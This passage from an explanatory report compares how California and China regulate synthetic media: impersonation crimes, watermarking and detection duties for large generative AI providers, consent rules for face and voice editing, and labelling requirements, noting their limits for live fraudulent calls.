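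California makes it a crime to impersonate a real person online in order to harm or defraud someone, whatever software the fraudster uses. Lawmakers scheduled the main duties of the state's AI Transparency Act to take effect on 2 August 2026. The act requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in synthetic pictures, video and sound, and to offer a free tool for recognising their own output. These measures help only when a video comes from a company the act covers.

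### China

China regulates the marking of synthetic video and the use of people's faces. Its rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 2023, require services to verify their users' identities. A service that lets users edit faces or voices must also prompt them to tell the person being edited and get that person's separate consent. This consent rule is more specific than Runway's published rules, but prompting users is weaker than requiring proof that the person agreed.

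A second set of rules has applied since 1 September 2025. Services must put a visible label on synthetic video that could mislead people and add hidden information to the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content must check for this information and warn viewers when they find it or suspect that a video is synthetic. The rules also forbid anyone from maliciously removing, forging or hiding the labels.

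These duties work better for videos uploaded to a platform than for private calls. A platform can examine a file before showing it to the public, but a call may never carry metadata, and there may be no distributor to check it. A fraudster who uses an unmarked tool can be punished if caught, but the victim sees no label during the conversation.
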